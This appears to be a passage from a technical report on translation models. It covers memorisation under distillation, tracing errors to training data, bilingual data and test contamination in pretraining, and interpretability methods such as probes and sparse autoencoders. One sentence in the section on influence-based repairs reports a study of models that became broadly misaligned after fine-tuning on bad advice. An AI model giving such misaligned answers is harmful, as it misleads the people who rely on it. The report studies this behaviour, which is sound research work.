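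Their remedy is to fine-tune the teacher briefly before it translates the corpus. They trained it for 200 steps on 500,000 pairs for which it was confident and its translation nearly matched the target. Students of the fine-tuned teacher had 59% fewer repeated phrases and 24% less extractive memorisation, with almost no change in BLEU. The reduction in memorisation varied so much between languages that this benefit is uncertain. Fine-tuning the teacher on random pairs made repeated phrases slightly more common, so the choice of data evidently mattered. The students' repetition also fell when the teacher kept several candidate translations at once instead of always taking the most probable next token.

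Another way to choose the teacher's translations is to sample them with some randomness. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that this may reduce hallucinations in students that translate into languages with little data, but makes little difference for translation into English.

Distillation does not always increase memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained students of general language models to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. One student could complete 0.07% of the training passages word for word, compared with 0.17% for its baseline. The student had memorised 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Students that trained on text written by the teacher,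 as translation students do, inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages. How a student is taught therefore seems to affect how much it memorises, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and definitions of memorisation, which may explain much of the contrast.

### Searching for the pairs behind a reported error

When a customer reports a mistranslation, a company may want to find the training pairs that caused it, remove them and retrain. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, tested whether TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints, could find these pairs. They planted errors in a German–English corpus, such as "January" for "August" and "Italy" for "Deutschland", and used the resulting mistranslations as queries.

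Plain TracIn compares gradients for whole sentences, so the researchers tried two changes that focus on the error. Gradient masking counts only the tokens where the system's output differs from a better translation. Gradient difference subtracts the gradient for the better translation from the gradient for the wrong one, much like the contrast between "himself" and "herself" that Sindlinger and colleagues used. The better translation can be an independent human reference or the system's own output with only the error corrected.

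They also tested a fault in which the system copies the German sentence instead of translating it. To cause this, they added 176,004 pairs whose "translation" was the source itself, which cut the BLEU score from 30.0 to 17.6. The table gives the share of planted pairs among the top 10% when pairs are ranked using gradients for the whole network.

| Search method | Wrong month or country | Copied source |
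|---|---|---|
| Plain TracIn | 44.2% | 99.4% |
| Masking everything except the error | 82.5% | Not tested |
| Difference from a human reference | 51.5% | 94.9% |
| Difference from the corrected output | 93.1% | Not tested |

The changes helped a lot with single wrong words, provided that someone had corrected only the error. A freely worded reference was less useful because it differed from the output in many other ways. For copied sentences, the plain method worked best, probably because the fault affects the whole output, leaving little else to cancel.

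Lam and colleagues argue that influence scores can find faulty training pairs that handwritten rules would miss, since the copied pairs they retrieved had no particular words in common. They did not compare the two approaches, however, and a short program that checks whether the source and translation are identical would also find every exact copy. Influence scores would be more useful for faults that nobody can describe in a rule.

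Even in these tests, the results depended on the choice of gradients. Using only the gradients for the source-word embeddings raised plain TracIn's score from 44.2% to 76.5% on wrong words but lowered it from 99.4% to 93.0% on copies. With gradients from the output layer, a query about "August" mistranslated as "January" often returned pairs that correctly translated "Januar" as "January". The hospital's auditor could have the same problem. Many of the forty leaflets may be accurate translations of German text that does contain "auf 20 mg", and deleting them could make the system worse at translating real doses.

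The researchers also failed to find a reliable rule for how many pairs to delete. The scores drop steeply over the first few dozen pairs and then level off, although thousands of the lower-ranked pairs are faulty. Cutting the list at the largest gap in scores would have removed fewer than five pairs on average. The study shows that TracIn can find planted errors, but the researchers did not retrain a system after removing pairs, so it does not show that deleting the pairs TracIn ranks highest fixes a translation.

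Copying can be a sign of too little training as well as of copied sentence pairs in the training data, at least when a model translates single words. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights on text in nine languages, without deliberately including parallel data. When the model was asked to translate single words, its most common error was to copy them, and at one stage copies made up 56.3% of its outputs. The rate then fell steadily as the model learned to translate.

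### Contrastive Error Attribution

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) takes the idea of a contrast further and tests it by retraining. Its method looks for training examples that make the wrong output more likely relative to the correct one.

The auditor begins with a few wrong outputs and corrects them by hand, changing as little as possible. Two copies of the model then receive a few extra training steps, one on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. Each training example *k* gets the score

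score(k) = loss on k after training on corrections − loss on k after training on errors

Suppose a leaflet's loss is 2.0 under the corrected copy of the model and 1.6 under the copy that makes the mistake. Its score is the difference, 0.4, which means the leaflet fits better with the second copy. A news article with a loss of 1.9 under both copies scores zero. This scoring method requires two ordinary passes through the corpus instead of a gradient calculation for every training example. Finally, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and uses it to find more examples like the high-scoring ones.

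Ladhak and colleagues first planted errors in news summaries, for instance by replacing "England" with "China". They gave the method five wrong summaries for each kind of error and measured average precision, which is 100% if every planted example ranks above all the others. Their method scored 93%, against 13% for the word search BM25 and 3% for TracIn. For the swap of London for Belfast, leaving out the contrast reduced the method's score from 96% to 18%. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2% to 87%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new way of measuring influence.

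### Did removing the data repair the errors?

The method partly worked in two tests on naturally occurring errors. In one, a model trained on *New York Times* articles had written summaries that mentioned people who were not in the articles. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 of these summaries, used them to find suspect training examples, and retrained the model without those examples.

| Examples removed | Chosen by | Rate of invented people |
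|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.05% |
| 20,000 | Contrastive Error Attribution | 11.90% |
| 50,000 | Contrastive Error Attribution | 5.24% |
| 50,000 | BM25 | 14.81% |
| 50,000 | TracIn | 17.86% |
| 23,000 | Automatic check for unsupported names | 7.14% |

Removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn changed almost nothing, so the improvement did not come merely from having less data. But removing the 50,000 chosen by the new method also lowered the summaries' overlap with human-written ones, from 44.5 to 42.5 on a standard measure.

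The other test used short restaurant descriptions that a model wrote from lists of facts. With five corrected examples, the new method reduced the rate of factual errors from 6.08% to 2.76%, while TracIn reduced it to 5.08%. Removing the training examples that failed a set of handwritten rules worked better, reducing the rate to 1.43%, but other researchers had written those rules after studying hundreds of examples. The test on copied translations did not include a direct comparison with rules.

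Neither test involved translation, though the task was similar because the output had to agree with an input. The method also assumes that faulty examples caused the errors. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that it might not help if a model had generalised wrongly from clean data, as the hospital's system may have done when it linked "doctor" with "he".

Newer work outside translation gives mixed support for repairs based on influence. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. Retraining on examples with high influence scores raised the rate of misaligned answers, and retraining on those with low scores lowered it. This worked better than choosing examples by how wrong and assertive they were. The most influential examples differed from model to model, so a list of harmful pairs for one translation system might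 not suit another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. It compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their answers. For the hospital, rewriting would mean correcting the English half of a faulty leaflet, which would keep its useful vocabulary in the corpus.

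A developer can also reduce hallucinations without finding their source. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models on pairs of translations in which the hallucinated one is marked as worse. This reduced hallucination rates by an average of 96% while preserving general translation quality, and by 89% in three target languages that the fine-tuning had not covered. All the translations were from English, and an automatic detector identified the hallucinations for the training data. A fine-tuned model could therefore still make small additions such as "to 20 mg" if the detector tended to miss such errors.

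## How much of a language model's translation score comes from bilingual data and leaked tests?

Removing training data and retraining can show the source of a model's skill as well as its errors. General language models often translate well even when their developers did not deliberately train them on parallel data. One explanation is that ordinary web text contains many translations. Another is that the test sentences and their reference translations were in the training data, in which case the models' scores overstate their skill.

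### Translations in PaLM's training data

PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, has 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched its training data for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. Their software labelled the language of every token and flagged passages with an unbroken stretch in each of two languages. It flagged 1.4% of all passages.

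Most of these did not contain translations. Of the 100 English–French passages the researchers read, 20 contained translations and 20 had a looser connection, such as a summary in the other language. Another 55 contained things like foreign book titles or unrelated texts from the same web page, and 5 were errors.

To count translations automatically, the researchers split the flagged passages into sentences and used a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that depends on its meaning rather than its language. They counted an English sentence and a non-English one as a translation pair if their numbers were similar enough. Only 0.34% of PaLM's passages contained such a pair, but these yielded more than 30 million pairs. The pairs were also good quality. A French–English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the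 same number of pairs from the WMT competition's parallel data.

Languages with more text in the corpus also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. This could help an auditor who has only a tokenizer-based estimate of how much German there was. But the correlation comes from a single corpus, and it would be weaker if a developer filtered out mixed-language pages. In the nine-language corpus that Körner and colleagues used, the rate of parallel sentences was 1.04% for English–German, between 0.9% and 1.6% for the other pairs with English, and about 0.5% for most pairs without English.

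### What happened when the translations were removed

Briakou and colleagues could not retrain PaLM, so they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on samples of its data. They replaced the passages containing translations with other bilingual text and then replaced all bilingual text with text in one language. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with five example translations in the prompt.

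| Text removed | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 30.4 |
| Passages with translations | 8.9 | 27.4 |
| All bilingual passages | 6.1 | 25.9 |

Without bilingual text, the small model lost 59% of its score and the larger one only 15%. Larger models may be better at learning to translate from separate texts in each language. Even an 8-billion-weight model trained on text filtered to keep only English scored 17.3 without examples in the prompt, compared with 24.0 for the model trained on everything. Some foreign text had probably slipped past the filter, and the English-trained model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Nobody knows how much PaLM's own score depended on its 30 million pairs, because the largest model in the experiment was less than a sixtieth of PaLM's size.

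The prompt can also cause a low score. When prompted to translate out of English without examples, PaLM produced text in the right language only 69% of the time. Using the language's own name for itself in the prompt, such as "Français" instead of "French", raised this to 97%. Quality rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference.

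### Separating translations from other mixed-language text

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer web text. They paired English with German, Spanish or French, using 60 billion tokens of each language, and identified the bilingual documents in two stages.

In the first stage, a program estimated the language of each sentence and combined the estimates for the whole document, giving longer sentences more weight. If *p* is the resulting share of English, the document's entropy is

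H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even mixture. Documents with an entropy above 0.1, about 5% of the corpus, went on to the second stage. This threshold is low enough that a document can pass with only one or two per cent of its text in the second language.

In the second stage, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights checked whether each document was really bilingual. About 2% of the corpus remained, and the model sorted it into three types:

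- Parallel documents (14%) have the same content in both languages. They include thesis abstracts, dictionaries and Airbnb listings.
- Code-switched documents (72%) move between languages without translating, as in some forum discussions or articles with foreign quotations.
- Miscellaneous documents (14%) contain unrelated text, such as a French notice about Flash Player attached to an English article.

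Parallel documents therefore made up about 0.3% of the corpus. For each language pair, the researchers trained four models with 1.35 billion weights from scratch. The first was trained on the full corpus and the second on the corpus without bilingual documents. The third had only the parallel documents put back, and the fourth only the code-switched ones. The table gives their BLEU scores, again with five examples in the prompt.

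| Direction | Full corpus | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

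Shao and colleagues report that average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8 without bilingual documents. It recovered to 20.2 with the parallel documents but only to 12.4 with the code-switched ones. The last three averages don't match the scores in their table, which average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but either way the parallel documents account for most of the loss.

Restoring code-switched text nearly doubled the Spanish–English score, so the researchers' description of its contribution as minimal is accurate for German but not for Spanish. Some documents classed as code-switched may contain short translations, such as a quotation followed by its meaning in English. The study had only one model for each combination of languages and data, so part of the difference between languages may be due to chance.

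### Wrong language and missing detail

Part of the loss occurred because the models often wrote in the wrong language. The researchers classified 1,000 outputs from the English–German models by language. With the full corpus, 86.6% of the outputs were in German. Without bilingual documents, only 43.6% were, and most of the rest were in English. Restoring the parallel documents raised the share to 89.7%, while restoring code-switched text raised it only to 45.2%.

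The German outputs were also worse, with a BLEU score of 17.4 with the full corpus and 7.7 without bilingual documents. Wrong-language output and poorer German would each roughly halve the overall score alone, so wrong-language output accounts for a large part of the loss but not all. A better prompt might fix the wrong-language output, as it did for PaLM, though these models already had five examples to follow.

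The researchers read 100 of the German outputs and found that they usually kept the main point but lost detail. One model translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" without "immediately", and in another sentence, "kids" became "family". If the hospital's system had this weakness, it might correctly report that a doctor lowered a dose but leave out how quickly.

The models' activations suggest why translation gets worse without bilingual documents. Shao and colleagues tested how often a sentence's closest match in the other language was its translation. In a middle layer, this was 93.7% for the model trained on the full corpus and 92.5% for the one trained without bilingual documents. For single words, it fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Without bilingual documents, the model could still match whole sentences by meaning but was worse at matching individual words. Performance on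 answering questions about a text and choosing sensible story endings also changed much less than performance on translation.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) also found that languages can come to share representations without parallel data. This bears on the Interlingua Hypothesis, the idea that a model translates through such shared representations. Leino and Tiedemann trained four English–Finnish models on text that was 0 to 5% parallel. The percentage made little difference to how closely the two languages' representations matched at the end of training. An auditor therefore can't infer from well-matched sentence representations that a model trained on much parallel data.

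### When the model sees the translations

The effect of parallel data also depends on how the developer arranges it. Qorib, Li and Ng (*Just Go Parallel*, 2025) trained models with 1.1 billion weights on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English. In most of the experiments, about 4 billion of these tokens came from Indonesian–English and Chinese–English sentence pairs. They varied where the pairs appeared in the training data and measured BLEU with five examples in the prompt.

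| Placement of the pairs | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Throughout, but with each sentence separated from its translation | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| At the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| At the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

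Separating the sentences from their translations removed most of the benefit, even though the model saw the same sentences. When the pairs came at the start of training, the model lost its ability to translate once they ran out and training continued on other text. The scores for that setup overstate the benefit because they come from the best checkpoint.

Models trained on pairs in only one direction could not translate in the other. Without examples, one model scored 44.2 from English to Indonesian but 0.07 from Indonesian to English. The hospital should therefore ask for a German–English score, because if the system specialises in one direction, an English–German score might be a poor guide to how well it translates German into English.

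Later work complicates the advice to put parallel data last. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole English documents and their machine translations into French, placing each document either next to its translation or separate from it. After 120 billion tokens, BLEU was 34.0 for paired documents followed by separate ones, and 22.3 for the reverse order. It was 19.3 with only separate documents and 14.2 with only paired ones.

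The two studies may not conflict. In Huang and colleagues' second stage, the models continued to train on plenty of French, whereas Qorib and colleagues' models went back to mostly English text and could forget the other languages. The scores also fluctuated. The model trained only on paired documents dropped to 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and later recovered, so comparing models at a single point in training can mislead. An auditor needs to know how and when a model was trained on parallel data, as well as how much of it the corpus contains.

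In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) tested whether a model learns to translate better from matched translations than from unrelated text in the same languages. They took OLMo 2, an open English model with 7 billion weights, and trained it further on sentence pairs in English and ten other languages, mostly Southeast Asian. In a second version, they kept the English sentences but replaced each translation with unrelated text in the same language. This lowered BLEU from 31.1 to 22.0 for translation out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English.

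This may overstate the value of correct translations, because the second model learned to follow an English sentence with unrelated text, which could have damaged its ability to translate. A model trained on ordinary text in each language, without false pairs, scored 24.2 and 30.2. The real translations added about 7 and 8 points over that model.

### Planting a translation test in the training data

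A model trained on a test's own translations can score high on that test without translating new text equally well. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured this contamination by planting test sentences in pretraining data. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, each trained on 325 billion tokens, of which 5% were parallel data.

The researchers first searched the corpus for test examples. They counted an example as leaked if a single match covered more than 70% of the tokens in its source or its reference. About 10% of the test examples met this definition, and they removed these from the tests.

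They then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each example from the 2023 WMT test, in ten translation directions, to the training data. They trained some models on only the sources, some on only the reference translations, and some on both together in the format used for testing. To save computing time, they started each contaminated model from a checkpoint of the clean one and continued training on the altered data.

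Planting sources and references together always raised the scores, by up to about 9 BLEU points for the small model and 30 for the large one. The average increase was 2.5 times as large for the large model, which was also more sensitive to a single copy. More copies generally inflated the scores further. Planting only sources or only references had small and inconsistent effects.

The test examples are good parallel data, so training on them might have helped the models translate better in general. To check this, the researchers also evaluated the models on the 2024 WMT test, which they had not added to the training data. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the clean one, so in such cases most of the gain did not come from better translation ability.

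Inflation also depended on when the model saw the copies. When the large model saw 100 copies early in training, its German–English inflation spiked to about 70 BLEU points, then shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Copies spread throughout training left the most inflation at the end. This is probably the more realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their data.

The largest figures probably overstate the inflation from an ordinary accidental leak. Sources and references often sit in separate files on the web, and the inflation was smaller when the researchers planted sources and references as separate texts. They also ran only one training run per condition, and a ten-point rise in BLEU means different things at different levels of quality. However, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and inflation might be worse in bigger ones.

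Contamination had almost no effect for languages the models could barely translate. For translation from Yoruba, the large model scored 1.4 BLEU without contamination and 1.3 after training on 100 copies of the test. The model apparently needed some ability in a language to benefit from the leaked answers.

### Leaks across translation directions

FLORES-200 is a widely used translation test with the same sentences in about 200 languages. A model trained on the English–Tamil version has therefore also seen the reference answers for translating every other language into Tamil. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by comparing Bloomz, an open model with about 7 billion weights that had FLORES in its fine-tuning data, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reportedly did not.

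The researchers had Bloomz and Llama translate between every pair of 15 languages and looked for implausibly high BLEU scores. A good translation that uses different words from the reference may get a high COMET score for its meaning but a BLEU score of only 40. A BLEU score of 80 suggests that the model is reproducing the reference. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages, while Llama's best scores were mostly between 30 and 40.

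Other tests confirmed the suspicion. From English to Tamil, Bloomz scored 87.6 on FLORES but 0.1 and 0.8 on two other collections of translations. From English to Malayalam, it scored 75.4 on FLORES and less than 0.3 on the others. Some texts being harder to translate than others could not explain differences this large.

Bloomz even scored above 10 when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it had not trained on, into a few of the other languages. The researchers reproduced the leak across directions by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. BLEU rose by up to 16 points for most pairs that did not include English, even though the model had not trained on those pairs. But COMET fell for nearly all pairs, so the model probably got worse at translating the sentences it had not memorised.

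Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to memorised references, but Kocyigit and colleagues found that planting references alone did little. The results may differ because Bloomz and the fine-tuned Llama had learned each reference as the answer to a translation request. A sentence with the same meaning in another language could then lead the model to reproduce that reference, which would be less likely if the model had only read it as ordinary text.

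Bloomz could still score highly when the wording of the source changed. The researchers replaced the Vietnamese source sentences with Llama's translations of the Portuguese versions, and Bloomz still scored 79.4 into Tamil. It scored 62.2 with paraphrases of the original Vietnamese, although these shared more words with the original than Llama's translations did. A developer who removed only exact copies of test sentences could therefore leave much of the problem in place.

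The back-translations had often kept names and numbers, so the researchers tried replacing these in the source. Replacing all of them in a sentence lowered Bloomz's BLEU by 10 to 20 points. The researchers recommend such replacements as a test for memorisation, but Llama's score also fell by about 10 points. Even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would lose points, because the reference still contains the old names. Checking whether the output contains a name that is no longer in the source would be more informative. For example, if Elon Musk's name replaces that of the scientist Raymond Damadian in the source but the translation still contains "Damadian", the model has almost certainly recalled the reference.

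Llama may not have been an uncontaminated control. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists FLORES as contaminated in Llama and six other models, based on earlier detection studies. Llama's modest scores suggest it had memorised far less of the test than Bloomz had, but contamination may still have inflated those scores somewhat.

Leaks can also vary widely between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search for the opening words of FLORES sentences in a corpus whose creators had tried to exclude those sentences. The search found no matches in 72% of 208 languages but 7,155 in Samoan. Finding no leaks in German therefore would not show that the same model's Samoan score was reliable.

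### What a buyer can infer from a published score

A published score measures how closely a system's translations matched the references on one set of texts. Parallel data and leaked tests both raise BLEU, so the score can't separate their contributions. Membership inference is unlikely to separate them either, because it works poorly on single pretraining texts.

A buyer can get better evidence by comparing scores on an old public test and one published after training ended. Suppose system A scores 45 on the old test and 31 on the new one, while system B scores 40 and 36. Harder texts could explain why both scores fell, but A's fell by 10 points more than B's. That is a reason to suspect that the old test was in A's training data, although A may be worse at the subjects in the new test. B would be the safer choice if the new texts resemble what the buyer needs to translate.

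The best test for the hospital would be a few hundred of its own notes, with reference translations that its translators have never published or shared with the vendor. The hospital would have to send the German notes to the system, but Kocyigit and colleagues' results suggest that exposing the sources alone inflates scores only slightly. The references should stay private so the hospital can reuse the notes to test the next version.

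## How are concepts found inside a model, and do the findings hold up?

The hospital could measure how often a pronoun comes out wrong by testing the system on the hospital's own notes, but that would not show whether the system had encoded the feminine gender of "Ärztin". An auditor has to study the activations to find that out. An auditor who already knows which concept to look for usually uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations.

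### How a probe works

Suppose the auditor collects 2,000 German sentences about people at work, half with a feminine noun such as "Ärztin" and half with a masculine one such as "Arzt". The auditor runs each sentence through the model and records the activations *h* at one layer, at the last token of the noun. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

p(feminine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

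Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probability is high for feminine nouns and low for masculine ones, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The numbers in *w* define a direction, and *w · h* measures how far an activation *h* extends along it. The auditor then tests the probe on new sentences. If the probe separates the two groups well, gender is readable from that layer.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They used the activations at each text's last token, when the model had processed the whole text. They chose the probes' settings on one part of the data and measured performance on another, as an auditor should.

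### Checking that the probe has not just memorised words

A probe can score well without relying on any grammar in the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb by recognising the word. A gender probe could memorise a list of nouns in the same way.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for probes that predicted parts of speech, such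 as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network memorised random labels almost as well as it learned the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

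Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe got 74.48% of the random labels right. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since a random label depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word.

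As a simpler precaution, the hospital's auditor could test the probe only on nouns outside its training set, where a memorised list would be useless. Even then, the probe might be detecting the ending "-in", which most feminine German job titles share.

### Removing a concept to see whether the model uses it

Even a good probe can't show that the model uses the information to choose a pronoun. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a concept and checking whether the model's output got worse. If *w* is the direction a probe relies on, scaled to length 1, then

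h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes everything the probe could read. A new probe may find the same concept along another direction, so the researchers repeated the step until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They did this at the last layer of BERT, which normally predicted 94% of words correctly in this test.

| Concept removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | BERT's word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
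|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. BERT may already have used the information in an earlier layer. Part of speech did matter, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions.

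The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. Removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. The researchers also gave BERT the removed labels back as an extra input and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information as well.

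*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the removal method is imprecise. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept. This did not happen with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection, the simpler one, removes the direction between the average activations of two groups, here feminine and masculine nouns. If removing that direction turned correct uses of "she" into "he", and removing random directions did not, the auditor would have good evidence that the system uses the gender information.

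### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only the concepts an auditor thinks to test, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts without being given any in advance. Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap, and only a few concepts are active at once.

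The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in *z* shows how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of *W_dec* is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

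loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. A larger λ makes it use fewer.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total activity of 7. The third alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 5, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to give that direction its own feature.

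The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. With λ = 1, the loss for the third feature is lowest at a strength of 4.5 instead of 5. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, a design called TopK. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Typically, 80 to 320 of those features were active at once.

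### One feature from label to steering test

Training an autoencoder produces features without names. Suppose an auditor trains one on the hospital's translation system and wants to know what feature 4,812 represents. The auditor collects the 15 texts that activate it most strongly, which contain words such as "Ärztin", "Patientin" and "Lehrerin" (a female doctor, patient and teacher). A language model then generates the label "feminine words for people" from these texts.

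The label then needs to be tested on new text. Korznikov and colleagues gave a second language model the label and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and had it predict which ones do. Getting 91 right would be encouraging, but the 50 texts that don't activate the feature are random, so even a vague label could do well.

Near misses are a harder test of a feature's label. "Insulin" and "Heparin" end in "-in" but don't name people, while "Hebamme" (midwife) names a woman without that ending. If the feature were active on "Insulin" but not on "Hebamme", "words ending in -in" would be a better label, and the original one would be badly misleading in hospital notes. If it were active only on "Hebamme", the original label would pass the test. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a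 label based only on selected activating texts as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence, and tests with near misses as stronger evidence.

Next comes steering, which means changing a feature's strength and watching the output. The auditor takes 50 notes in which the system turned a female doctor into "he", and increases the feature's strength from *z* to *z′* at the word "Ärztin":

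h′ = h + (z′ − z) d

where *d* is the feature's direction. This leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the auditor replaced *h* with the whole reconstruction, the reconstruction's errors could also change the translation. Suppose "she" now appears in 38 of the 50 translations, compared with 4 when the auditor makes an equally large change to an unrelated feature. If the doses and names stay the same, the edit has a specific effect on the pronoun.

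This still doesn't show that the system normally chooses pronouns this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit. The auditor should therefore also set the feature to zero on notes that the system translated correctly. If "she" becomes "he", those translations depended on the feature. If nothing changes, the system may hold the same information elsewhere.

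Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that the texts that activate a feature show when it is active, but not how it affects the output. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. For feature 4,812, these should include "she" and "her". In their tests on two open models, they compared pairs of features, and in 88 to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the comparison feature did. But by their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models favoured a coherent group of tokens. That share is approximate because they set the cutoffs themselves, but there are many features an auditor could not clearly interpret with this method.

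### Do learned features beat random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of the apparent success of sparse autoencoders depends on what they learn. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values throughout training. The "soft-frozen" version, whose feature directions could move only a limited distance from those values, came closest to the fully trained autoencoder. Its labels predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained one. It also did as well as the fully trained autoencoder, or better, on a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

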